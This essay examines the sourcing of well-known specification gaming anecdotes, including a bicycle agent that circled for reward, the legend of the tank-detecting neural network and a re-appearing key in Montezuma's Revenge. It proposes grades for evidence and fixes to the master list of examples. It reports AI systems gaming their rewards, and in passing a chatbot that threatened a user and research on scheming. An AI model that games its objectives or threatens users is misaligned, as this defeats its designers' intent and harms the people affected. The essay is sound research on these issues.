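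6. Look for records of the time, such as logs, videos, code and magazine articles. Failure usually means silence. Silence counts against a story only if the record covers the right experiment and its author had a reason to mention the event.
7. Ask the witness, and do it before showing them anyone else's version. An answer that repeats a published retelling phrase for phrase adds little.
8. Grade the result. The common mistake is to give the whole story one grade when the evidence supports only half of it.

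### The simulated bicycle

The bicycle row in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the 2024 copy of the master list, describes an agent (a learning program) that was rewarded for not falling over and for making progress towards a goal, but was not punished for moving away from it. The agent learned "to circle around the goal in a physically stable loop". Someone checking the story needs to confirm four things: the reward, the missing punishment, the circling and where the agent circled.

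Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* has the same sentence. The row credits him and links to his page, so the two are one version. The 2016 timeline of AI failures also has the bicycle circling its target. *Shaping*, a set of Brown University course slides (Parr, 2024), gives a different cause. In Parr's example, the designer adds a reward for balancing, and the agent may go in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. He presents this as something that can go wrong, without naming an experiment.

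Branwen and the master list both directly cite *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The abstract does not mention circling, but it reports that the two researchers solved the whole problem, first balancing and then riding to a goal, so the circling was a stage on the way to success.

Klassen's lecture slides quote the relevant passage from the body of the paper. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for making progress but did not punish it for retreating, and it circled "around the starting point" at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They add that the reward function actually rewarded this circling. Klassen's quotation ends there with an ellipsis, so readers who want the full explanation will need the paper itself.

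Ng, Harada and Russell published their paper on reward shaping in 1999, only a year after the bicycle paper, so it is worth checking for another early version of the story. Its abstract traces some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards of the wrong form, but does not mention the bicycle. The body of the paper may contain a retelling, which could show whether the circling had already moved from the start to the goal by then.

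The other is Cook, in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, which Branwen mentions beside the bicycle story. Cook complains that an earlier learning program needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line. He may mean Randløv and Alstrøm's program, but failing to ride straight is a different fault from circling for points, and a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

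| Version | What earned the reward | Where the bicycle circled | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randløv and Alstrøm, as quoted by Klassen | Driving towards the goal, with no punishment for driving away | Around the starting point | Radius of 20–50 metres; first experiments only |
| *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* | Progress towards the goal and not falling over, with no punishment for moving away | **Changed:** around the goal | **Dropped:** the radius and "first experiments". **Added:** "physically stable loop" |
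| *Specification Gaming Examples* | Same as Branwen | Same as Branwen | Same as Branwen |
| Parr | **Changed:** balancing, besides the reward for reaching the goal | **Dropped:** no place given | **Changed:** a possible outcome, caused by the risk in turning |

The reward for not falling over is probably a fair addition, because Randløv's January 1998 article describes punishing the agent whenever the bicycle fell.

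### Does it matter where the bicycle circled?

People tell this story to warn against rewarding progress without penalizing retreat. A little geometry shows that the warning depends on where the circle was.

Suppose the agent gets one point for every metre by which it comes closer to the goal, and loses nothing when it moves away. (The quoted passage does not give the actual formula.) Let it ride around a circle of radius r, with the centre of the circle at a distance c from the goal. During each lap its distance from the goal falls from c + r to |c − r| and then rises again. Only the fall earns anything, so

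points per lap = (c + r) − |c − r| = 2 × min(c, r)

If the circle is around a starting point far from the goal, the agent earns 2r per lap, or 40 to 100 points for a radius of 20 to 50 metres, even though it ends each lap where it began. If the circle is centred on the goal, c is zero and the agent earns nothing, because it never gets any closer.

So the master list describes a behaviour that this kind of reward would not favour, unless the loop was well off centre. The one-sentence warning still holds despite the mistake, but a teacher can't use the row to explain why the agent circled, and a sharp student may conclude that the story is wrong.

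Penalizing the agent for retreating, as Ng, Harada and Russell would, works in either place because the rewards and penalties over each lap then add up to zero. The steady reward for balancing in Parr's slides also accumulates with every lap, but his bicycle example illustrates a different problem, that a small regular reward can outweigh a large final one. He suggests adjusting the sizes of the rewards, which he calls tricky in practice. It would therefore be a mistake to cite his slides for the danger of leaving retreat unpunished.

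### Records of the bicycle, and questions for its makers

Randløv (1998) described the project at the time in the Danish magazine *Kvant*, in an article titled *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). She was then a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, in a group that Alstrøm supervised.

According to her article, the bicycle was a computer simulation with a vertical front fork, which made the equations simpler and the riding harder. At each moment the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. It fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance, and she stopped the training once it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. The article also includes maps of its routes. The longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres, while the map of the complete training run covers three quarters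 of a kilometre from top to bottom.

The article describes no goal, and therefore no circling for rewards. This doesn't count against the story, because she was describing the earlier task of staying upright. The maps are still a useful lead, because a group that plotted its routes in one set of experiments probably did so in the next, and a map of the circles would show where they were.

Randløv or Alstrøm could answer the two remaining questions: what the exact reward was in the first experiments, and whether the circles surrounded the starting point or passed through it. The second question matters because the program put the bicycle back at the same spot after every fall, and a circle ridden from there would normally pass through that spot rather than surround it. Neither answer is likely to change the main finding. The researchers' own description, published at the time, is enough to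 correct the master list.

A writer who has seen only Klassen's slides should cite the paper "as quoted in" the slides. The quotation is very probably accurate, but citing the paper alone would imply that the writer had checked the quotation against it.

### The network that detected the weather

In the tank story, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly, even on photographs the researchers kept out of training, but then fails on a new batch. Somebody notices that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on a day with one kind of weather and all those without tanks on a day with another, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

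Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had used the story as a warning and cited only a secondary source, so Branwen set out to find the primary one. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* he describes searching the web, Google Books, Google Scholar, online collections of books and papers, discussion forums and Twitter. He copied out each version with its date and arranged the versions by decade, back to the earliest.

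The oldest dated telling Branwen found is in a television documentary broadcast on 8 November 1991. The oldest printed ones are from 1992, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote one of them with his brother Stuart. Branwen also checked the 1972 edition of Dreyfus's book on the limits of computers, but the story appears only in the 1992 revision. Two people told him they had heard the story earlier, in 1984 and in 1990. Both accounts are from memory, and in the 1984 version the army had trained pigeons.

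The table has seven of the versions he collected.

| Teller | What the network had to tell apart | What it used instead | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows | New pictures of the same woods |
| Fraser, 1998 | Trees with and without tanks | Colour of the sky | The Pentagon ordered more photographs |
| Rice University lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Sharp pictures under blue skies against fuzzy spy photographs | Robot tanks shot at everything or at nothing |
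| Hayles, 2006 | Real tanks and plywood ones | Clouds | A third set of pictures |
| Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Film developed differently | Researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | The network "found" a tank hidden completely behind a dune |
| Poggio, 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Brightness | Analysts noticed later |

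Some of the differences between versions reveal who copied whom. In the versions from 1992 to 1997 that compare scenes with and without tanks and specify the weather, the tanks are in sunshine. Neil Fraser's web page of 1998 puts them under clouds, and adds 100 photographs of each kind, half of them locked away for testing, and a Pentagon that insists on a further test. A computing textbook of 2003 and Yudkowsky's version of 2008 both have the clouds, the same numbers and the Pentagon's demand. These three versions probably belong to one line of descent, so it would be misleading to count them as independent witnesses. Editors of old manuscripts similarly infer that scribes who share an unusual reading probably copied from the same ancestor.

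Dreyfus's versions of the story also show how a caveat can be lost. The 1992 article introduces the story as "the legend of" an early application of neural networks. In his book of the same year, Dreyfus tells it in nearly the same words but leaves out "the legend of".

### Fredkin's remark and the Philco-Ford project

In February 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky to say that the story came from him. He recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up afterwards and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one. He suggested that the network had only learned "the difference between a bright picture and a dim picture".

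Branwen connects this with a project at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a layered network to recognize tanks in aerial photographs, and published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method worked well enough that the Army agency paying for it classified the final reports. The agency then gave a group working on optical filters the funding it had promised to Kanal and Randall.

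In Branwen's reconstruction, Fredkin makes his remark, and nobody in the room can tell whether he is right. Listeners repeat it because it is a good point, and soon they are describing the possible flaw as an actual one. The researchers cannot publish their later results, so nobody contradicts the rumour. To explain how the failure was discovered, different tellers invent different details. Dreyfus then puts one version into print, and many later writers take it from him.

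This account is plausible, but some parts have much better support than others. We have only Fredkin's word, given fifty years later, that he made some such remark. By then he could have heard the legend and recognized it, rightly or wrongly, as his own. He never claimed that anyone had confirmed his guess. Branwen infers from this that nobody did, which is reasonable, since Fredkin would have enjoyed reporting that he was right.

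The link to Kanal and Randall is weaker. Fredkin does not name the speaker, and the approximate year and possible venues come from Branwen, not Fredkin. The subject and the period fit, and Branwen notes that the number of images in the 1964 paper matches the legend. That match suggests a connection, although the earliest printed versions he collected have no numbers. However, Kanal says that his team set the network's weights by statistical estimation, not repeated training, so it would be odd for Fredkin to remember it as a random net that someone trained. A conference programme listing Fredkin and either Kanal or Randall would strengthen the link considerably.

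Branwen goes further and argues that this project could not have made the mistake in the legend. His main evidence is an image filter, the Laplacian, which the team described in a report of 1962. In its simplest form, the filter replaces the brightness p of each point with a comparison to its four neighbours:

L = 4p − (sum of the four neighbours)

Brightening the whole picture by an amount b adds 4b to both the first term and the sum subtracted from it, so L does not change. The 1962 report says that the filter "eliminates absolute brightness scale". A network that receives only L therefore cannot tell a bright picture from a dim one in the way Fredkin suggested.

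The network might still detect shadows, because shadows have edges and the filter keeps edges. In the Dreyfus version, shadows are what the network learned. Branwen partly answers this objection by saying that the photographs seem to him to have similar lighting, perhaps by design. But he also finds the 1964 paper's description "somewhat opaque", and writes only that it is not clear to him that the network could have relied on overall brightness. The introduction to his essay omits this caveat and states that the researchers "correctly constructed their training dataset" to avoid the problem.

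His central conclusion still holds up well. Nobody has produced a first-hand report of the failure, a name for the network that failed, or a document from before 1991 that describes it, and the colourful details contradict one another. It is very unlikely that the story happened as people tell it. It is much harder to establish that no military network of the 1960s ever confused tanks with sunshine, because the Army classified the reports most likely to show such a mistake. Branwen replies that some of those reports should have come out after half a century. A request for the Philco-Ford final reports would test that directly.

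### Signs of a legend

Three of Branwen's reasons for doubt make useful tests for other stories.

Vague attribution is the easiest problem to spot. People who tell the tank story say it happened to "the Army" or "some NATO researchers", and they often add that it may be apocryphal. In 1994 Fernando Pereira repeated it on a mailing list about computer risks and asked whether anyone knew if it had happened. Branwen quotes no reply. A named witness is much better, even without documents, because someone can write to that person.

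The next test is to see where the citations stop. Citations for the tank story stop at Dreyfus or someone more recent. Branwen observes that a real event can usually be traced to some obscure older document that is recognizably the origin of the popular version, though the two often differ. His example is the claim that one graduate student was expected to solve computer vision in a summer at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of AI research. The claim badly distorts its source, a 1955 proposal for ten people to work for two months in the hope of a significant advance on one or more problems.

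The last test is how much the details vary. Branwen lists thirteen questions on which versions of the tank story disagree, including the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether there was a neural network at all. Some drift is normal in true stories too, as the bicycle story shows, but a checker can correct the position of the circle in that story because one document records it. No document settles the details of the tank story.

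A true story can fail all three tests. If a network had misread the weather in 1963 and the only account was in a classified report, people outside the project would have passed the story on without names or a source, and with details that changed at every telling. Failing the tests is a good reason to stop presenting a story as fact, but a weaker reason to call it false.

### Five grades

A grade records how far the trace got, not how likely the story is to be true, although stories traced further are more often true.

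| Grade | What the trace reached | Example | Model citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A reproducible artefact, which other people can run or inspect | The robot arm that moved the table instead of the block | Chopra (2018), issue 920 in the code repository openai/gym, on the environment FetchPush-v0; add the software version and the date of any rerun |
| B | An account of the event from the time, by someone who ran the experiment | The bicycle that circled its starting point | Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, pp. 463–471 of the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, as quoted in Klassen (2016) |
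| C | A first-hand account from later, with no record of the event | The carbon atoms on a single point | William Punch, recollection in the 2018 collection; event undated, no record found |
| D | A second-hand account that names a witness | The vibrating soccer player | David Andre and Astro Teller, as reported by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999); no account by either witness found |
| E | Nothing: no witness to the event and no source for it | The network that detected the weather | Folklore, in print since 1992; no primary source found; see Branwen, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* |

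The story of the boat that circled and hit the same targets over and over, another favourite from the master list, gets a B. OpenAI ran the experiment and described it in its own post, and the master list links to a video. The post also suggests remedies, such as having the program learn from human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. The story would get an A if outsiders could train the same agent on the same game and see it circle.

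The behaviour and its explanation often deserve different grades. The Q*bert player's jump gets a B, but its two conflicting explanations should stay ungraded until someone checks the game. The grade also needs a date, because someone can resume the trace at any time. If one of Punch's physicists still has a printout with every atom at the same coordinates, the carbon story moves from C to B.

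## Correcting a story and getting the correction to travel

Someone who finds a mistake in a story still has to get the correction to the people who repeat it. One possible correction reached the master list, in the row about *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player moves through chambers collecting keys and diamonds. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the 2024 copy of the list, a program playing the game learned "to exploit a flaw in the emulator to make a key re-appear". A note in brackets adds that this may be an intentional feature of the game and links to a discussion on Hacker News.

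An emulator is software that imitates an old console so that its games run on a modern computer. If the key comes back because of a flaw in the emulator, it would not come back on a real Atari. But if the game's designers meant the key to come back, the program was just playing well, and the row does not belong on a list of specification gaming.

### The key in Montezuma's Revenge

OpenAI's blog post *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (4 July 2018) describes how the program learned. A person first recorded one good game. The program began practice near the end of that recording. Each time at least 20% of its attempts matched the person's score for the rest of the game, the starting point moved back a little, until the program could play from the beginning. OpenAI rewarded it for its score, not for copying the person, so it could do things the person had not done.

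OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the page that accompanies the program's code, attributes the re-appearing key to "a flaw in the emulator" and notes that it comes back 4 minutes and 25 seconds into the video. The key's row in the master list has almost the same sentence.

That December, two of the researchers, Salimans and Chen, published *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), which no longer mentions a flaw. They write that enough time had passed for the key to re-appear, and that the program used this "feature of the game that was unknown to us." The video runs at double speed, so this happened almost nine minutes into the game. In this account the key comes back by itself and the program takes advantage of it, whereas in the first version the program makes the key come back.

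Salimans and Chen do not explain the change. The Hacker News discussion may have prompted it, or they may have found the problem some other way. In either case, the note in the master list has more support than just the forum thread it links to, because the people who ran the experiment had dropped the original explanation. The 2024 copy of the list still linked to the blog post, the video and the thread, but not to the paper. The post and the paper have the same title, so a maintainer who saw the paper mentioned could easily have assumed the list already cited it.

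The paper does not settle the matter, since it cites neither the game's manual nor its code. A checker could play the game on an original console, take the key and wait. If the key came back, that would rule out the emulator as the cause. Showing that the designers intended it would take more evidence, such as a timer for the key in the game's code. An accidental bug in the game itself would also fit the paper's description, and the row would then still qualify as specification gaming.

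There is a second unannounced change between the post and the paper. Suppose that a player needs N correct moves in a row to earn any reward. According to the post, starting from a demonstration cuts the learning time from exponential in N to linear in N. In the paper the learning time is quadratic, and Salimans and Chen explain why with a simple game in which one of two moves is right at each step and the other sends the player off a cliff. Random play needs about 2ᴺ steps to reach the end. With a demonstration, the program learns the last move first, then the one before it, and so on. It has N moves to learn and needs on the order of N steps for each, so

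learning time ∝ N × N = N²

For N = 20, 2ᴺ is about a million, N² is 400, and linear time would be proportional to 20. The method is still a huge improvement, but anyone who quotes the post will overstate the gain.

Neither correction reached the code page. OpenAI last changed the code on 22 November 2018, before the paper came out, and marked it as an archive with "no updates expected". A copy of the page from January 2025 still gives the emulator as the cause, so anyone who checks the page will find the older explanation.

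The code page has a caveat that should be added to the row in the master list. Some training runs never succeeded, and the one that did had to be restarted from a saved point halfway through. Salimans and Chen add that training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they could not measure how consistent the method was. The row's phrase "the agent learns" therefore describes a single successful run.

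### Changes between versions of a paper

The 2018 collection also changed without telling its readers. The NERO story lost its "apparently", and other stories changed too.

| Story | Early preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon atoms | The physicists left, "possibly because" they wanted a problem solver and not an "edge case detector" | The physicists left; no reason given |
| Costly genes | Some populations kept the genes even when the researchers repeated the experiment many times | Adds that the repeats started from the same population |
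| Antoine Frénoy's discovery | He thought the overlapping genes were an artefact of the program | He thought they were "likely an uninteresting artefact" |
| Elbow-walking robot | It "happily walked on its elbows" | It "successfully walked on its elbows" |

The journal version also adds a story about evolved programs that fill up with useless code. The edits to the NERO and carbon stories were already in the preprint's fourth version.

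Most of these changes are improvements. The physicists' motive was only a guess, so the carbon story is more reliable without it. The detail about the repeats helps readers judge how general the result is, because repeating an experiment from one starting population is weaker evidence than repeating it from many. Frénoy's case is harder to judge. Lehman and colleagues use it in the journal to show that researchers overlook interesting results, and "uninteresting" makes it a better example. Frénoy is a co-author and may have supplied the word himself, but the paper doesn't show whether he did.

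The later text is therefore not always safer to quote. Its wording is more cautious about the physicists but less cautious about the bug in NERO. A writer who relies on a detail should compare the versions, which takes only a few minutes because the preprint server keeps each one with its date. But the journal text has no list of changes, so a writer may not know there is anything to look for.

Journals formally correct a published article with an erratum, a dated notice that the publisher links to the article. This works well for definite mistakes. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2010 paper for the program that deleted its answer files, but the story is in Westley Weimer's slides, and an erratum could fix that in one sentence. An erratum is less suited to the NERO bug. Nobody has ruled out the bug as the cause, so the problem is an omitted doubt rather than a known error. Lehman and colleagues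 could still post a new version of the preprint with a short list of changes, which would suit that case better.

### What a reader of the spreadsheet can see and do

Krakovna can correct a row of the master list in seconds, without an editor or a publisher, but hardly anyone will know. The list is on Google Sheets, which shows a file's history only to people who can edit it. Other readers see only the current text and cannot tell whether a row has changed, who changed it or why. The note on the key has no date and no name.

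None of the list's eight columns shows whether a row has been verified or disputed, so whoever doubted the emulator flaw had to say so in the description. One advantage is that anyone who copies the description also copies the note. But readers cannot sort or search for disputed rows, and they cannot tell whether anyone has checked a row that has no note.

Reporting a mistake is also harder than it should be. The line at the top of the spreadsheet invites readers to "Submit more examples" through a form but does not mention corrections. A reader who knows that the NERO paper has no wall-climbing robots in it could send a correction through the form meant for examples, comment on one of Krakovna's posts or write to her. The note on the key shows that people sometimes do this, but many others probably don't report the mistakes they find.

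### Copies that stay behind

The 2024 copy of the master list is a file in somebody's code repository. An accompanying note gives the web address it came from, but no date. A single commit added both files, 80 lines in total. If Krakovna corrected the NERO row in the master list, this copy would still give the old source.

A different copy on the code-sharing site GitHub rearranges the material under the heading *Goal Misgeneralisation*, which is the name of another problem. The introduction and most of the examples describe specification gaming, in which the objective itself is faulty. In goal misgeneralization, the objective is correct, but the system learns some other goal that happened to work during training and pursues it in new situations. The heading may have come from a related list of goal misgeneralization examples, which is linked at the top of the master list.

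This copy includes examples from 2022 and 2023 that are missing from the 2024 file, such as a Microsoft chatbot that threatened a user. It must therefore have drawn on another source, perhaps a newer edition of the master list. Some of the differences below may come from that source rather than from whoever made the copy.

- The note on the key is gone, and the emulator flaw is once more a plain fact.
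- The row on Elite Dangerous no longer mentions the networking issue. It describes an AI that "exploited bug to craft overpowered weapons", although the type of algorithm is given, quite fairly, as "Unknown".
- The row on the vibrating soccer player now names the witnesses, which is a real improvement. But David Andre has become "Andrew".
- In the 2024 file, a row about a game that simulates evolution describes creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves. The GitHub copy keeps that row's title and source but replaces the description with the story of PolyWorld's cannibals, which also has its own row.

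The last mistake is the most harmful. The GitHub copy almost certainly contains one story pasted in twice, but it looks like independent reports from two programmers, Larry Yaeger in 1994 and someone called Schumacher in 2018, who each saw creatures breed in order to eat their young.

The stories about the mushrooms and the backwards Roomba are missing from the newer list. Both had problems, so somebody may have removed them on purpose, but they may also have got lost when the list was rearranged. Without a record of the removal, a reader who remembers the mushroom story from the older list can't tell whether to stop using it.

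The soccer row suggests that corrections and errors spread in the same way. Someone credited the people who had seen the player vibrate, but listed them as "Andrew and Teller", a misspelling that will make them hard to find in a search.

### What happens to corrections in other fields

Academic publishing has much better systems for making corrections than a volunteer spreadsheet does, but its corrections often fail too. In *Affirmative Citation Bias in Scientific Myth Debunking* (2019), Kåre Letrud and Sigbjørn Hernes examined 613 articles that cited any of three publications, each of which had exposed a scientific myth. They classified each article as affirming the myth, rejecting it or staying neutral.

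| Position of the citing article | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed the myth | 468 | 76% |
| Neutral | 105 | 17% |
| Rejected the myth | 40 | 7% |

So about three quarters of the articles cited a debunking and repeated the myth anyway. Presumably many of their authors needed a reference for a familiar idea, searched for it and did not read what they found. A researcher convinced by a debunking may simply stop mentioning the myth, which leaves no citation to count. The figures therefore measure how people who still write about a myth use its debunking, not how many people the debunking persuaded.

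Retraction is a stronger measure, in which a journal withdraws a paper and marks it as unreliable. In *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (2021), Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider studied 7,813 retracted papers in biomedicine and found 13,252 passages citing them in articles published after the retraction. Only 722 of these passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Some citing authors had probably finished writing before the retraction, since an article can take months to appear, but that is unlikely to account for most of the remaining 95%.

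These percentages would be a poor guide to AI anecdotes. A retracted paper is often wrong throughout, whereas a row in the master list usually needs only a different source or one more clause. People also reuse the rows in talks and blog posts, and nobody has counted those uses. In both cases, though, corrections fail because the people repeating the claim don't look where the correction appears. Journals put retraction notices on their own websites, but an author who works from a saved file or someone else's reference list never sees them. A lecturer with an old copy of the master list misses its corrections in the same way, and the legend of the neural network and the tanks still circulates despite Branwen's essay.

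In the first study, nine rows of the master list link to Branwen's essay debunking the tank legend. Someone in a hurry could cite that essay as a source for the legend. A correction is harder to misuse if its title and first sentence state what is true.

### How to make a list correctable

Most of what the master list lacks would fit into a few extra columns and a second sheet.

1. Give every row a permanent number, and never reuse it. Titles are not stable enough. "Playing dumb" in the 2024 file is "Playing dead" in the GitHub copy, and "Text generator" has become "Negative sentiment". They can also be ambiguous, because the list has three rows about *Montezuma's Revenge* and two of them involve a key.
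2. Use separate columns for the witness, the record and the grade. The A to E scale of the previous section would do for the grade, with "not checked" as the starting value.
3. Log every change on a second sheet that anyone can read, with the date, the row number, the old wording, the new wording and the reason.
4. Keep withdrawn rows visible, with the reason. The Elite Dangerous row could stay in place, marked "Withdrawn: a networking bug, with no optimizer involved". If it simply vanished, somebody would sooner or later submit it again.
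5. Ask for corrections on the same form as new examples.
6. Tell the people who reuse the list. A maintainer can find many of them by searching for an odd phrase from the row, such as the bicycle's "physically stable loop". On GitHub, anyone can usually report a problem to the owner of a copy. An archived page like OpenAI's is beyond help, so the row itself should warn readers about it.

With these changes, the row on the key might look like this. The number is invented.

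| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 41 |
| Description | In one successful training run, a program playing *Montezuma's Revenge* used a key that had re-appeared after some time. Its makers had not known that this could happen. |
| Witness | Tim Salimans and Richard Chen |
| Record | Their paper of December 2018, section 4.2; video at 4:25 |
| Grade | B for the behaviour; cause not checked |
| Status | Disputed: if the game's designers intended this, it is not specification gaming |
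| Last change | Removed "flaw in the emulator", which the 2018 paper no longer mentions. OpenAI's code page still has the old wording. |

Someone who copies only the description cell will now pass on a true statement, whatever the explanation turns out to be. Writing descriptions this way is probably the most useful habit for a maintainer, because a note in brackets is easily lost, as the GitHub copy shows.

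The AI Incident Database, which also covers Elite Dangerous, already follows some of these rules. It gives each incident a number and groups the news reports about it under that number. Editors review submissions before publishing them. The database defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry does not commit the editors to every detail of a story. It also keeps the reports separate from the editors' description, so the editors can correct the description without changing the reports.

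The reports in the Elite Dangerous entry include Frontier's explanation about the network, yet the description at the top still says an AI "went rogue". Good structure makes a mistake easy to correct once somebody notices it, but somebody still has to compare the reports with the summary. The database is also a larger project with several editors, and its rules would be too much work for a spreadsheet that one researcher maintains in her spare time.

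### The cost for a volunteer

Tracing all 62 rows properly would take 124 hours at two hours a row, which is optimistic for a story like the vibrating soccer player. Krakovna spent ten hours on the first fifty examples, so a remedy that takes this long will not happen.

The basic structure takes far less time. Numbering the rows takes a few minutes. If the maintainer spends two minutes on each row, entering the witness where one is obvious and "not checked" everywhere else, the whole list takes about two hours. After that, the work depends on how many corrections readers send. If ten arrive in a year and each takes half an hour to check, log and pass on, that adds five hours a year, and contributors could do part of this work by supplying the quotation and page number themselves.

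Moving the list to a code repository would save some of this effort, since the software dates every change and shows the old and new text side by side. The person who saved the 2024 file has already shown that the list fits this format. But many contributors are not programmers, and a spreadsheet with a form is easier for them. A maintainer could keep the spreadsheet and still have a record of changes by saving a dated copy to a public repository after each edit.

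Marking many rows "not checked" will probably make the list look less convincing at first, which matters to someone who uses it to persuade people. But the label doesn't make the rows any less reliable, and a sceptic who finds an unmarked mistake will trust the other 61 rows less. The label also helps volunteers see where to start. The corrections for NERO, the mushrooms, the bicycle and the soccer player need no further research, so anybody with permission to edit the spreadsheet could make them now.

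## Deciding what the stories can be used to show

A story with an excellent source can still be cited for a claim it doesn't support. OpenAI's own post about its circling boat is good evidence that the behaviour occurred, but no evidence that programs do this often or more than they used to. People use the stories for four purposes, each of which needs different evidence. The grades in the table come from the tracing scale, which runs from A (outsiders can rerun or inspect the case) to E (no witness and no source).

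| Use | Typical claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "A program has scored well by exploiting a physics bug." | One case graded A or B; a C if the speaker calls it a recollection |
| Mechanism | "Paying for progress without charging for retreat makes circling profitable." | An explanation that holds up on paper or, better, in a rerun (A); the example can be invented if the speaker says so |
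| Rate | "Models cheat in 2% of runs." | A count of all the runs, including the uneventful ones; no grade is enough |
| Trend | "Models cheat more than they did last year." | Rates measured in the same way at different times; no grade is enough |

An existence claim is enough to refute someone who thinks a certain kind of cheating is impossible, and it requires only one counterexample, without a control group or a large sample. When a story is used to teach a mechanism, the explanation matters more than the event. The master list's bicycle story describes a real experiment, but it is a poor way to teach the mechanism because it puts the circle in the wrong place.

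### The case for fifty examples

Krakovna's argument that fifty loopholes persuade people whom one does not is really about hindsight. A loophole looks obvious once someone has found it, but a designer has to think of it beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that a designer has a 90% chance of foreseeing each of fifty loopholes, independently. The chance of foreseeing every one is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

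or about one in 200.

The argument is weak because the fifty loopholes come from dozens of separate projects, so no designer has to close them all. It depends on how many loopholes a single task has, which the list doesn't show. If a task has three, the same designer has a 73% chance of foreseeing them all. The best support for Krakovna therefore comes from stories in which one researcher closed a loophole and evolution found another. Krcah's jumping creatures exploited a flaw in a score he had already repaired once, and Ofria's organisms got around two versions of his test before a different method worked.

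Lehman and colleagues say that the diversity of their anecdotes highlights how "common and widespread" surprises are in digital evolution, though they offer no formal proof that it produces them. They also cite a well-known result in computer science, that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them.

It is fair to call surprises "widespread", because the stories come from more than 50 researchers and involve robots, circuits, games and simulated organisms, so one careless laboratory or one faulty simulator cannot explain them. A selection of "greatest hits" cannot show how often surprises happen, though, so it doesn't support calling them "common". The result from computer science explains why surprises are possible but not how often they happen, since a program whose exact output nobody can predict may still do roughly what its author expects almost every time.

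### What 62 uncertain rows can establish

A worked example shows how much a list of doubtful stories can prove. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 62 rows in the 2024 copy of the master list is true with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Then

chance that no row is true = 0.3⁶² ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³

expected number of false rows = 62 × 0.3 ≈ 19

chance of at least one false story among three = 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

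So the list would prove beyond reasonable doubt that specification gaming happens, even with about 19 false rows in it, because that takes only some true rows. But a speaker who picked three rows for a talk would need all three to be true, and would have a 66% chance of telling the audience at least one false story.

A probability of 0.7 is probably too low, since most of the stories look more likely than that. At 0.95, the speaker still has a 14% risk of telling at least one false story. Reducing that risk to 5% requires each of the three stories to have a probability of just over 0.98. This is a good reason to choose stories by grade rather than by how funny they are.

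The rows are not really independent, because many share a source or an editor, and one person's bad habit could make several of them false. In the extreme case, all 62 would be true or all would be false. The chance that none is true would then be 30%, and the speaker's risk would be the same. If the rows instead formed ten equal, independent groups, each entirely true or entirely false, the chance that none is true would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

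The existence claim therefore holds even if the rows are substantially dependent on one another. The estimate of 19 false rows becomes less precise, because the standard deviation (the typical distance from the expected number) rises from under 4 rows when the rows are independent to about 9 when they fall into ten groups.

### Why more rows never give a rate

Suppose that researchers everywhere do N runs, that a fraction g of the runs involve gaming, and that a fraction r of the gamed runs end up on a list. Then

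number of rows = N × g × r

A list of 60 gaming cases could come from 1,000 runs, with gaming in 10% of them and 60% of those cases reported. It could also come from 10 million runs, with gaming in 0.1% of them and 0.6% of those cases reported. The lists would look the same, although gaming is a hundred times more common in the first set of runs. Adding another thousand cases would not show how common gaming is, because nobody submits the runs without gaming and nobody knows what share of the gaming cases got reported.

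Counting rows by year fails for the same reason. The 2024 copy of the master list has no example from after 2021, presumably because fewer people were filling in the form, not because specification gaming had nearly stopped. The "exponential trend" in the 2016 timeline of AI failures could come from more AI systems, more failures per system or more people writing about failures, and the timeline cannot be used to tell these apart.

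### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the most thorough criticism of anecdotes in AI safety. It examines research on scheming, which is when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want, and compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

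The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers recorded such feats without calculating how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had started out as a believer, documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous "sentence" of 16 signs was a repetitive plea for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

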